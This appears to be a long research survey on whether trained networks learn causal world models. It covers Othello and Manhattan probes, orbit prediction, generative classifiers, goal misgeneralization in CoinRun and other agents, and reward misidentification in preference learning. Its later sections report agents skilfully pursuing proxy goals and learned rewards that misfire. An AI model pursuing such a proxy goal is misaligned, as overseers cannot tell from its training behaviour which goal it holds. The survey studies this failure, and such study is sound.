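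One experiment tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting. The correct settings of the other five varied, and only the expert knew them. After learning from the expert, the model overestimated the chance that its own attempts would open the lock. Further training on its own attempts, labeled as successes or failures, reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. This made the model's expectations more accurate, but its success rate hardly changed (16.3 percent before and 17.1 percent after).

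The hidden information can also be the identity of whoever is acting. In a game from the same paper, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners start with diamonds. A model that learned from these players and tries to act like a winner will therefore start with diamonds only a third of the time, even though it would win every time it did. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with diamonds rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining eventually leads to an optimal policy, provided the original players sometimes took each possible action.

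An imitator can also catch up with the expert if the hidden information gradually becomes clear during the task. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, prove that imitators do this better if they train on situations that their own actions lead to. Imitators that train only on recordings of the expert treat their own early mistakes as the expert's choices and tend to repeat them. In several control tasks, these imitators did worse when they could see earlier steps, while imitators that had trained on the results of their own actions used those steps to work out what the expert knew.

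### Learning to experiment from recordings

Sometimes the expert starts with no better information than the learner and has to find out how a system works by experimenting. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies imitators of such an expert.

Each episode used a new causal graph with five variables, A to E. The expert first changed each variable once and saw how the others responded. It then found out which variable to maximize and chose the best intervention. A network with memory learned to predict the expert's actions from recordings and never acted during training.

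D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any of the training graphs. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D or on a causal chain through D, and the agent had to maximize E. It earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more often than they matched those of simpler rules, such as changing whichever variable correlated most strongly with E.

A second test had ten variables, and the agent was told which five mattered. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations missing from its training data.

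These results are consistent with the limits on learning causes from passive data, because the recordings contained interventions and their outcomes. There was also no hidden confounder, since the expert's experiments followed a fixed order from a random starting point and its final choice depended only on outcomes that the learner could also see. The learner could therefore match the expert's performance by imitation. However, the theory doesn't imply that a network will apply the strategy correctly to causal links it has never seen, so that part of the result is empirical.

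The training data also had to be varied. The original experiment used 1,277 different graph structures. With 428, the agent did less well on new links, and with 195 it did poorly. The agent also had to be able to experiment during the test, and agents that could only watch the variables change on their own did much worse. Changing the form of the relationships mattered less. Agents trained on linear relationships still earned over 75 percent of the best possible reward when the relationships were nonlinear.

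In a harder task with images, the agent had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. It learned much better if it also had to predict a written explanation of each result during training. In another version, the rewarded object always stood out in all three ways, so the recorded actions and rewards didn't show which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape then chose objects by shape, because the explanations supplied the missing causal information.

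Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They showed it four examples in which, say, only color or shape ever mattered. It could then discover by experiment that texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did much worse at discovering this if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting after finding the answer. Texture always came last in the order of experiments, so those examples never showed the expert testing it.

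They conclude that text can teach a model about interventions, since the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone reads about them. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) similarly argues that language models learn causal knowledge from scientific writing because the people who wrote it understood what causes what.

### Tests on newer models

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes less encouraging results from earlier tests with a "blicket detector", a machine that responds only to certain objects. Agents trained by cloning or by trial and error learned the causal structures they had seen but failed on new ones. They may have seen too few structures in training, since Lampinen and colleagues' agents also failed when they had seen only 195.

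Researchers are now testing whether language models can run such experiments themselves. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) gives each model 48 trials in which it has to find out which objects activate a machine, and whether one is enough or several must be combined. *CausaLab* (2026) creates a new hidden causal model for every episode, so a language model can't succeed by recalling causal facts from its training.

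Neither test can show whether passive training is enough. Developers usually train today's language models further on feedback about the models' own outputs, so a model that experiments well may have learned to do so by acting. To repeat the 2023 test with a newer model, researchers would need one trained only to predict text.

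## Do high-performing networks contain causal models in practice?

When researchers say that a trained network contains a model of its environment, they can mean any of three things:

- An observer can compute the model from the network's choices.
- An observer can decode the model from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.
- The network uses the model when it chooses.

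The theorems about competence show only that a model can be computed from a network's choices. Richens and colleagues note that their method therefore works even when a company keeps the network's activations private. But it can miss knowledge that the network has but doesn't act on. A network that predicts well but plans badly may exceed the theorem's limit on failures, even though someone examining its activations could find an accurate model. Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect any choice.

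### A table of right answers

In the sleep example, someone makes a person exercise with probability q and otherwise makes them sleep badly. If exercise causes good sleep, the agent's best guess changes at q = 0.625. A table with a row for every hundredth of q would list "sleeps badly" up to 0.62 and "sleeps well" from 0.63. An agent that looks up its guesses in this table makes almost no mistakes, although the table contains no graph and no probability of good sleep. So a model that can be computed from a policy may not be a model in any ordinary sense.

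The usual reply is that the table still holds the same information. Its rows imply that the probability of good sleep after exercise is between 0.79 (0.5/0.63) and 0.81 (0.5/0.62). If good sleep caused exercise instead, the table would be different, so whoever filled it in had to find out which caused which.

The reply is right about what an agent has to learn, but it doesn't show that the agent can use the information for anything else. For example, the table determines how many more people would sleep well if everyone exercised, but an agent can't find that number just by looking up rows.

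A network's limited size is a better reason to expect it to contain something more compact than a lookup table. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, setting it to 0 or setting it to 1. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, over a million, without counting mixtures of interventions. A causal graph in which each variable has at most two parents needs no more than 40 probabilities. A network that handles every combination but can't store a million entries must exploit some regularity. That regularity need not be a graph, though, and few real networks face so many interventions.

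### Decoding and editing an Othello board

The best-known attempt to find a model inside a network used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw only the names of the squares played, never the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 percent when they removed every game with one particular opening move from the training data.

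They then trained probes, small classifiers that guess from the activations whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simple linear probes never got below 20 percent, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" depending on whose turn it is, and a linear probe for these categories was up to 99.6 percent accurate. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that these models also learned the board layout, with up to 99 percent accuracy in a test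 without labeled boards.

Probes show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then let the network continue its computation. If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test positions, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Measured against the same edited boards, its predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors compared with 2.59). Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

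This is good evidence that the network uses the board, but it doesn't always seem to need the board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network may use several methods at once.

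### Do the edits assume what they are meant to prove?

Richens and colleagues warn that arguments from such edits can be circular. Suppose that whenever we edit an agent's representation of the world, its behavior changes as if the world had changed. Such an agent has low regret under interventions, which Richens and Everitt proved requires a causal model. An argument that assumes the agent always responds this way therefore already assumes that it has a causal model.

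The Othello experiments measured how the network responded to edits instead of assuming it, and the network could have failed the test. So I think the warning doesn't undermine the result for the boards tested. It does apply to concluding from edits to single squares that the network would respond correctly to every edit.

Richens and colleagues also point out that researchers train most probes on the right answers, which can make it unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. This is less of a concern with linear probes, which can do little computation of their own. Finally, a board is only a state, while a world model in their sense must also predict the result of each action.

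### Legal turns on an impossible map

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping track of the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

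Two stricter tests compare the continuations a network allows after different sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is possible from only one of those states, the network should allow it only after the sequence that leads there.

They applied these tests to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the turns between them. The start and destination came from real taxi rides or were chosen at random, and the turns followed the shortest route, the shortest route under simulated traffic, or a random walk. The largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters.

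| Result | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same state, same continuations | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Recognizes continuations that tell two states apart | 20% | 24% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. But it usually failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, even though a probe could decode the current location.

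Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. Their method used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the network's false streets.

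The faulty maps mattered when there were detours. Each detour replaced the network's turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability, and detours occurred with a fixed probability at each step. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99 percent without detours to 66 percent when 1 percent of turns were detours, and to 6 percent when 10 percent were. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, but its share also fell to 51 percent when three quarters of the turns were detours.

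The same contrast appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the same-state test 98 percent of the time and almost always finished games legally, whatever moves were forced on it. A network with the same design trained on championship games never passed, and when 10 percent of its moves were random, only 5 percent of its games stayed legal. Expert players rarely make strange moves, so their games contain little information about what happens after one. The championship dataset was also much smaller, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

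### Predicting orbits without gravity

Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee that a network has found the mechanism behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

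They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fits its answers. The right formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five didn't include distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right formula every time.

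The wrong formulas are weak evidence, because a search for a formula that fits poor predictions can return almost anything. But a broader test supports the conclusion. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the physical state. The copies often gave different answers when the states were similar, and they also often gave similar answers when the states differed.

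They also ran this test on Othello networks and found that the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. This result is compatible with the accurate probes of Nanda and colleagues because the two methods measure different things. The probes learned from many thousands of games, while each of these small tasks had only 100 examples. A network can contain information without relying on it when it learns something new from little data. Learning to predict moves still helped with some new tasks. A transformer trained on moves learned to tell which player had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch.

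### Kepler or Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialized code. The codes for neighboring positions therefore started out as unrelated as those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, so the network lacked the accurate measure of distance it needed to work out gravity.

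Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, as in Newton's theory.

A short calculation shows why the limit matters. Over a small time step,

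next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

To predict the next position from only the last two, a network has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. If its input covers a long stretch of the orbit, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue it without computing any force.

Both methods predict undisturbed orbits well, so the training data give little reason to prefer either. Their predictions would differ if something pushed the planet. The old ellipse would no longer apply, but the force rule would work again once the network had seen two positions after the push. The choice between them therefore came from an assumption the researchers built in, that the future depends only on the recent past. Their simplified orbits also keep the sun's pull at a given distance fixed. In the original data the star's mass varied tenfold, so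 two positions would not be enough to determine the acceleration.

### Which conditions did the networks miss?

None of these failures contradicts the theorems, because each network falls short of at least one of their conditions.

| Network | What it does well | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | Mostly legal moves in expert play | Competence after unusual moves |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | Short, legal routes to new destinations | Competence after forced turns |
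| Orbits | Positions of undisturbed planets | Any test of adaptation to interventions, or any actions and goals |

The Manhattan case is the clearest. The theorem about agents with many goals allows goals that include an action, such as "turn west now, then reach the destination". A detour amounts to such a goal, and the networks often failed at it. In a city where each turn always leads to the same place, every transition probability is 0 or 1, so the theorem's limit on the error is zero. One could therefore recover the street map perfectly from an agent that met the theorem's conditions, even if it had a high failure rate.

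The orbit network only makes predictions. Nobody changed a planet's mass or speed partway through an orbit and included the change in the network's input, so its accuracy doesn't measure its regret under interventions. Its poor force predictions don't establish whether it contains a causal model either, because they reflect what it learned from further training rather than everything its original predictions depended on.

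The Othello network trained on random games passed nearly every test of legal play, but legal play is a single task. For the theorem about many goals to apply, the network would also have to pursue goals about the board.

### World models from noisy demonstrations

If networks fail because their training data vary too little, more varied data should help. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tested this with simulated teams that open doors in the right order, navigate around each other, or let each other pass in a narrow corridor. Team members' hidden intentions influence several actions at once, so a learner may mistake coordination for physical causation. For example, it may conclude that a car moves because the car beside it does, when both are responding to a green light.

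Their remedy is to make the experts act partly at random. Each action follows the rule

(1 − σ) × expert's policy + σ × random policy,

where σ is between 0 and 1. With σ = 0, the data contain only expert behavior. As σ rose, a causal discovery algorithm recovered more accurate graphs, and the learned world models made better predictions when the agents behaved in hostile ways absent from the demonstrations. In the navigation task, the error fell by up to a factor of 100. Adding more demonstrations with the same σ made little difference.

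Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs accompanied better predictions because randomness (σ) improved both. The link disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues compared models with the same σ. When agents could see the whole environment, a network without any graph did as well as one that used the discovered graph to weight its inputs. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the environment or when the layout changed, and a corrupted graph was worse than none.

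These results suggest that a network can learn what actions do without an explicit causal graph, provided the data contain enough variation in the actions. But if every team member has to randomize its actions independently, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy can grow like 1/σⁿ for n agents. With σ = 0.1, each extra agent then increases the data needed tenfold. Too much randomness also made some models transfer less well. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using random actions outside simulation without separate safeguards, since a robot that acts at random can do damage.

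### Classifiers that model the whole input

Changing what a network has to predict can also make it rely less on spurious correlates. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns how likely the image is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two on five standard tests of distribution shift, training every model from scratch. In the Waterbirds test, for example, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, and the hardest cases are those where bird and background don't match. The "after shift" columns give the accuracy on the hardest group, in a new domain, or both:

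| Test | Ordinary, no shift | Generative, no shift | Ordinary, after shift | Generative, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (cell images) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

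The generative classifiers also beat three methods designed to counter spurious correlates, though on CelebA the best of the three came within half a percentage point of them. On CivilComments, the gain came with a large loss of accuracy on ordinary comments.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the classifiers are trained. Once an ordinary classifier can label most pictures correctly from the background, its error on them is already small, so training does little to make it learn about the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the bird.

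A generative classifier can then give more weight to whichever feature agrees with the label more consistently. Suppose the bird's shape indicates the right label 99 percent of the time and the background does so 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent given the label. If they disagree, and both labels are equally common, the odds are 99 to 19 in favor of the shape. But if the background were right 99.9 percent of the time, the odds would be 999 to 99 in favor of the background. The weighting depends on how consistent a feature is, not on whether it is causal, so the classifier avoids a shortcut only if the shortcut fails often enough in training.

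### Recalling causes and discovering them

Language models raise a further problem, because people have already written so much about what causes what. A model that outputs the claim that smoking causes lung cancer may only be repeating the conclusion of published studies. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people build a new causal model on the spot when they face an unfamiliar situation. A test of whether a language model can discover causal relationships must require it to do the same.

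A model can also recall how to investigate something, as in the experiments where a language model learned from examples how to find out which feature of an object mattered. Recall can therefore aid discovery, but a correct answer about a well-known cause is evidence only of recall.

In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix all the seats. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether five further statements were consistent with each set. Its answers for the two sets matched on all five statements in only 21 percent of cases. The test is strict, because a single mismatch counts as a failure. If mismatches were independent, 21 percent would correspond to agreement on about 73 percent of individual statements.

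A small experiment in the orbit study comes closer to separating recall from discovery. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

Anyone who recognizes that the outcomes follow the law of gravity needs only one of the ten values to calculate the outcome at another position. In one example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the sun is at the origin, so the squared distance is 728. The outcome there is 0.0000291. Multiplying it by the squared distance gives 0.0212, and under gravity this product is the same at every position. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the outcome must be 0.0212/657, or about 0.0000323.

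Most of the models' predictions were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to those predictions was Newton's law. Their training text had certainly included that law, so they lacked the ability to recognize that it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced the three it tested, so it is weak evidence about language models today. The models also had no chance to act, and the problem would have been easier if they could have moved the planet and read off the new force.

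## Can an agent model causes correctly and still pursue the wrong goal?

An agent can know exactly how its environment works and use that knowledge to pursue the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to compute a good policy for any utility function over its variables. This includes utility functions that encode the wrong goal, so the model doesn't determine which goal the agent pursues.

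Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent skillfully pursues a goal other than the one intended in training after a distribution shift. Often this is a proxy goal, which agrees with the intended goal in the training situations but not in all others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong behavior by mistake. Goal misgeneralization can occur even if every reward in training was correct.

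### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test levels it was in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

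An agent could miss the coin for three different reasons:

| Failure | What has gone wrong | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | It can't handle the new levels | Dies or gets stuck |
| False belief | It pursues the coin but is wrong about where the coin is | Skilfully reaches the wrong place |
| Wrong goal | It pursues something other than the coin | Skilfully reaches the wrong place |

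Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They call a failure goal misgeneralization if the intended reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second does. On scripted paths through a small grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the path of a policy that had lost its way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean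 that a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well.

Counting missed coins is a poor measure of the failure because the coin is often on the agent's route anyway. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that ignored the coin and chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the wall on the right with the coin in plain view behind it.

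When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more random levels helped further. A little variety was not enough in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. The researchers put the cheese anywhere within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents kept using the location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

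They also ran a test that helps distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief. An agent that pursued the coin and believed it was at the wall should stop there. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. This suggests its goal was to move right, although a belief that the coin is always further to the right would also explain the behavior.

Different parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. These agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The reward estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Yet the actions chosen by the other component took the agent past that point.

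### A partner that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit colored spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it receives its past rewards as an input. During training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent learned to follow it.

The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, which would usually score 0 or 1. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This loss of skill lowered its score much less than following the wrong partner did.

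The obvious explanation is that the agent learned the goal of following its partner, but an agent with the right goal and an unshakable belief that its partner knows the order would behave the same way. That belief was true throughout training, but it would have to be strong enough to survive the penalties, which makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it requires only that the agent's behavior fit some other goal, not that the agent represent one internally.

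### Low regret on which goal?

The theorem about local interventions defines regret relative to a known utility function. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trained agent may have learned to pursue a different utility function.

In the sleep example, an agent that sees whether a person exercises and tries to guess how they sleep does best to guess "sleeps well" for exercisers and "sleeps badly" for everyone else. The same policy is best for an agent whose goal is to say "sleeps well" when the person exercises and "sleeps badly" otherwise, regardless of how the person sleeps. Nothing in the training situations distinguishes the two goals.

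Now suppose noisy roadworks make everyone sleep badly without affecting how much they exercise. An agent with the intended goal always guesses "sleeps badly" and earns 1 point. An agent with the proxy goal still guesses "sleeps well" for exercisers, so it earns 0.5 on average. Its regret is 0.5 on the intended utility and zero on its proxy utility.

If an agent has low regret on the intended utility after this change, it can't be pursuing the proxy goal. The theorem assumes low regret, which excludes goal misgeneralization in every shift that separates the two goals. Someone who has only watched the agent in training doesn't know whether that assumption holds.

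Low regret on the proxy also yields a causal model, but only of what influences the proxy. Suppose the proxy agent adapts to every local intervention, even when it can't see whether the person exercises. An observer who knows the agent's real goal could then work out how gym membership affects exercise. The agent's guesses would contain no information about how exercise affects sleep, because sleep is not an ancestor of the proxy. The recovered model provides no evidence that the agent has the right goal, however accurate the model is.

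Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous if two utility functions have the same optimal policies in all its situations. They prove that if a training method may output any agent that is optimal in an ambiguous environment, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof is simple, since training performance can't distinguish that agent from one with the right goal. The result doesn't show how likely this is, because real training methods favor some solutions over others.

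In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, so it could earn the reward by pursuing either the color or the shape. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent preferred the color, going for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

### When a goal looks like a belief

A wrong goal can also mislead an observer about what an agent knows. In the earlier example, an agent guesses whether a person will sleep well without seeing anything about them. Someone makes the person exercise with probability q and otherwise makes them sleep badly. The agent's guess changes at q = 0.625, from which an observer can infer that exercise gives an 80 percent chance of good sleep, but only if the agent values both correct guesses equally.

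Now suppose the agent values a correct "sleeps well" at 1.2 and a correct "sleeps badly" at 1. The chance of good sleep is 0.8q, so the agent prefers "sleeps well" when

1.2 × 0.8q > 1 - 0.8q,

which is true when q is above 0.568. An observer who assumes that both guesses are worth 1 would calculate 0.5/0.568 = 0.88 and conclude that the agent overestimates the benefit of exercise. In fact, its belief is exactly right.

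This doesn't contradict the theorem. The agent's regret on the intended utility is never more than about 0.09, and the mistaken 0.88 is within the range (0.73 to 0.89) that the theorem allows for a regret of up to 0.1.

A bet with known odds separates the two explanations. Someone makes the person sleep well with probability q and badly otherwise, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about exercise.

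| Agent | Flip when exercise is uncertain to work | Flip with known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.8, values both guesses equally | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Believes 0.8, values "sleeps well" at 1.2 | 0.568 | 0.455 |
| Believes 0.88, values both guesses equally | 0.568 | 0.5 |

The flip with known odds shows how the agent values the two guesses. Dividing this flip by the first one gives the agent's belief, which is 0.455/0.568 = 0.8 in the second row and 0.5/0.568 = 0.88 in the third.

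The test can fail if the agent's values depend on the circumstances. Suppose a correct "sleeps well" is worth 1.2 to the agent only if someone has made the person exercise. The agent then flips at 0.5 in the bet with known odds, and again seems to believe 0.88. To find the mistake, the observer would have to repeat that bet while making everyone exercise.

An observer can detect some wrong goals because no belief could explain the agent's choices under the intended goal. Suppose the agent's real goal is to say "sleeps well" when the person exercises. Half of the people who are made to sleep badly still exercise, so the chance of exercise is 0.5 + 0.5q, and the agent says "sleeps well" for every q above zero. At q = 0.1, that answer would fit the intended goal only if exercise led to good sleep with a probability of at least 5, which is impossible. The observer can conclude that the agent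 either has another goal or doesn't understand the intervention that makes people sleep badly.

The idea of capability in Shah and colleagues' definition suggests a way to tell these two explanations apart. If the agent needs only a few more training examples to guess correctly after such interventions, it probably already had the knowledge, but if it has to learn the task almost from scratch, it probably didn't. Researchers can also look inside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to an agent's environment with probes of its internal representations. If a probe finds the coin's true position in an agent that runs past the coin, a false belief about the position becomes a less likely explanation. But as with other information that probes find, the position may be present in the network without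 affecting the agent's choices.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even if an observer knows an agent's goal, past behavior may not show what the agent will do after its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that knows exactly what each of its decisions leads to in its training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the agent's causal model.

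In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients are healthy after treatment 0 and 60 percent after treatment 1. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 percent of the training patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match all the training data but disagree about the new patients:

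| Share of patients who are healthy | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned the first model will choose treatment 1, and one that has learned the second will choose treatment 0, even though nothing in their earlier behavior distinguishes them.

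Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if two shares add up to more than 100 percent: the share of patients on treatment 1 who had the relevant blood pressure and were healthy (40 percent), and the share of patients on treatment 0 who had that blood pressure and were ill (20 percent). They add up to 60 percent, so the observer can't rule it out. Neither share can be larger than the share of patients who had that blood pressure, so the observer can make a prediction only if that blood pressure was already common in training.

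If the agent also knows the effects of its decisions in other environments, the observer can often narrow down the agent's behavior further. But if the agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. These results don't conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the observer in that theorem sees what the agent does after every local intervention.

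Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder. With a known goal, the success rate the AI expects from treatment 1 could be at most 0.4 below the rate it expects from treatment 0. If the AI has its own measure of health, and at least 90 percent of the patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy by the AI's, the difference could be as large as 0.64. If nothing is known about how the two measures relate, the difference could be 1, so the data provide no information.

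Friedl and colleagues describe this analysis as covering only proxies that remain correlated with the intended utility after a shift, but the calculation only requires the proxy and the intended utility to agree in training. It does need some assumption of this kind, and in practice somebody has to justify that assumption without seeing the agent's goal.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Often nobody can write down the intended goal as a reward function. Developers instead show people pairs of results, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then train an agent to maximize the learned reward. A common formula for the probability that someone prefers B to A is

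exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward.

Preference comparisons can be ambiguous in the same way as training levels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face. Comparisons between those attempts fit a reward for bringing the spoon closer to the mouth, but they also fit a reward for moving it as far back as possible, under which a spoon 10 centimeters behind the mouth scores higher than one at the mouth. The reward model learned something close to the second reward, and the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

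The researchers tested this on three tasks, training each reward model on 52,326 comparisons. A program generated the answers from a known reward, so they could check the results against that reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
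| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

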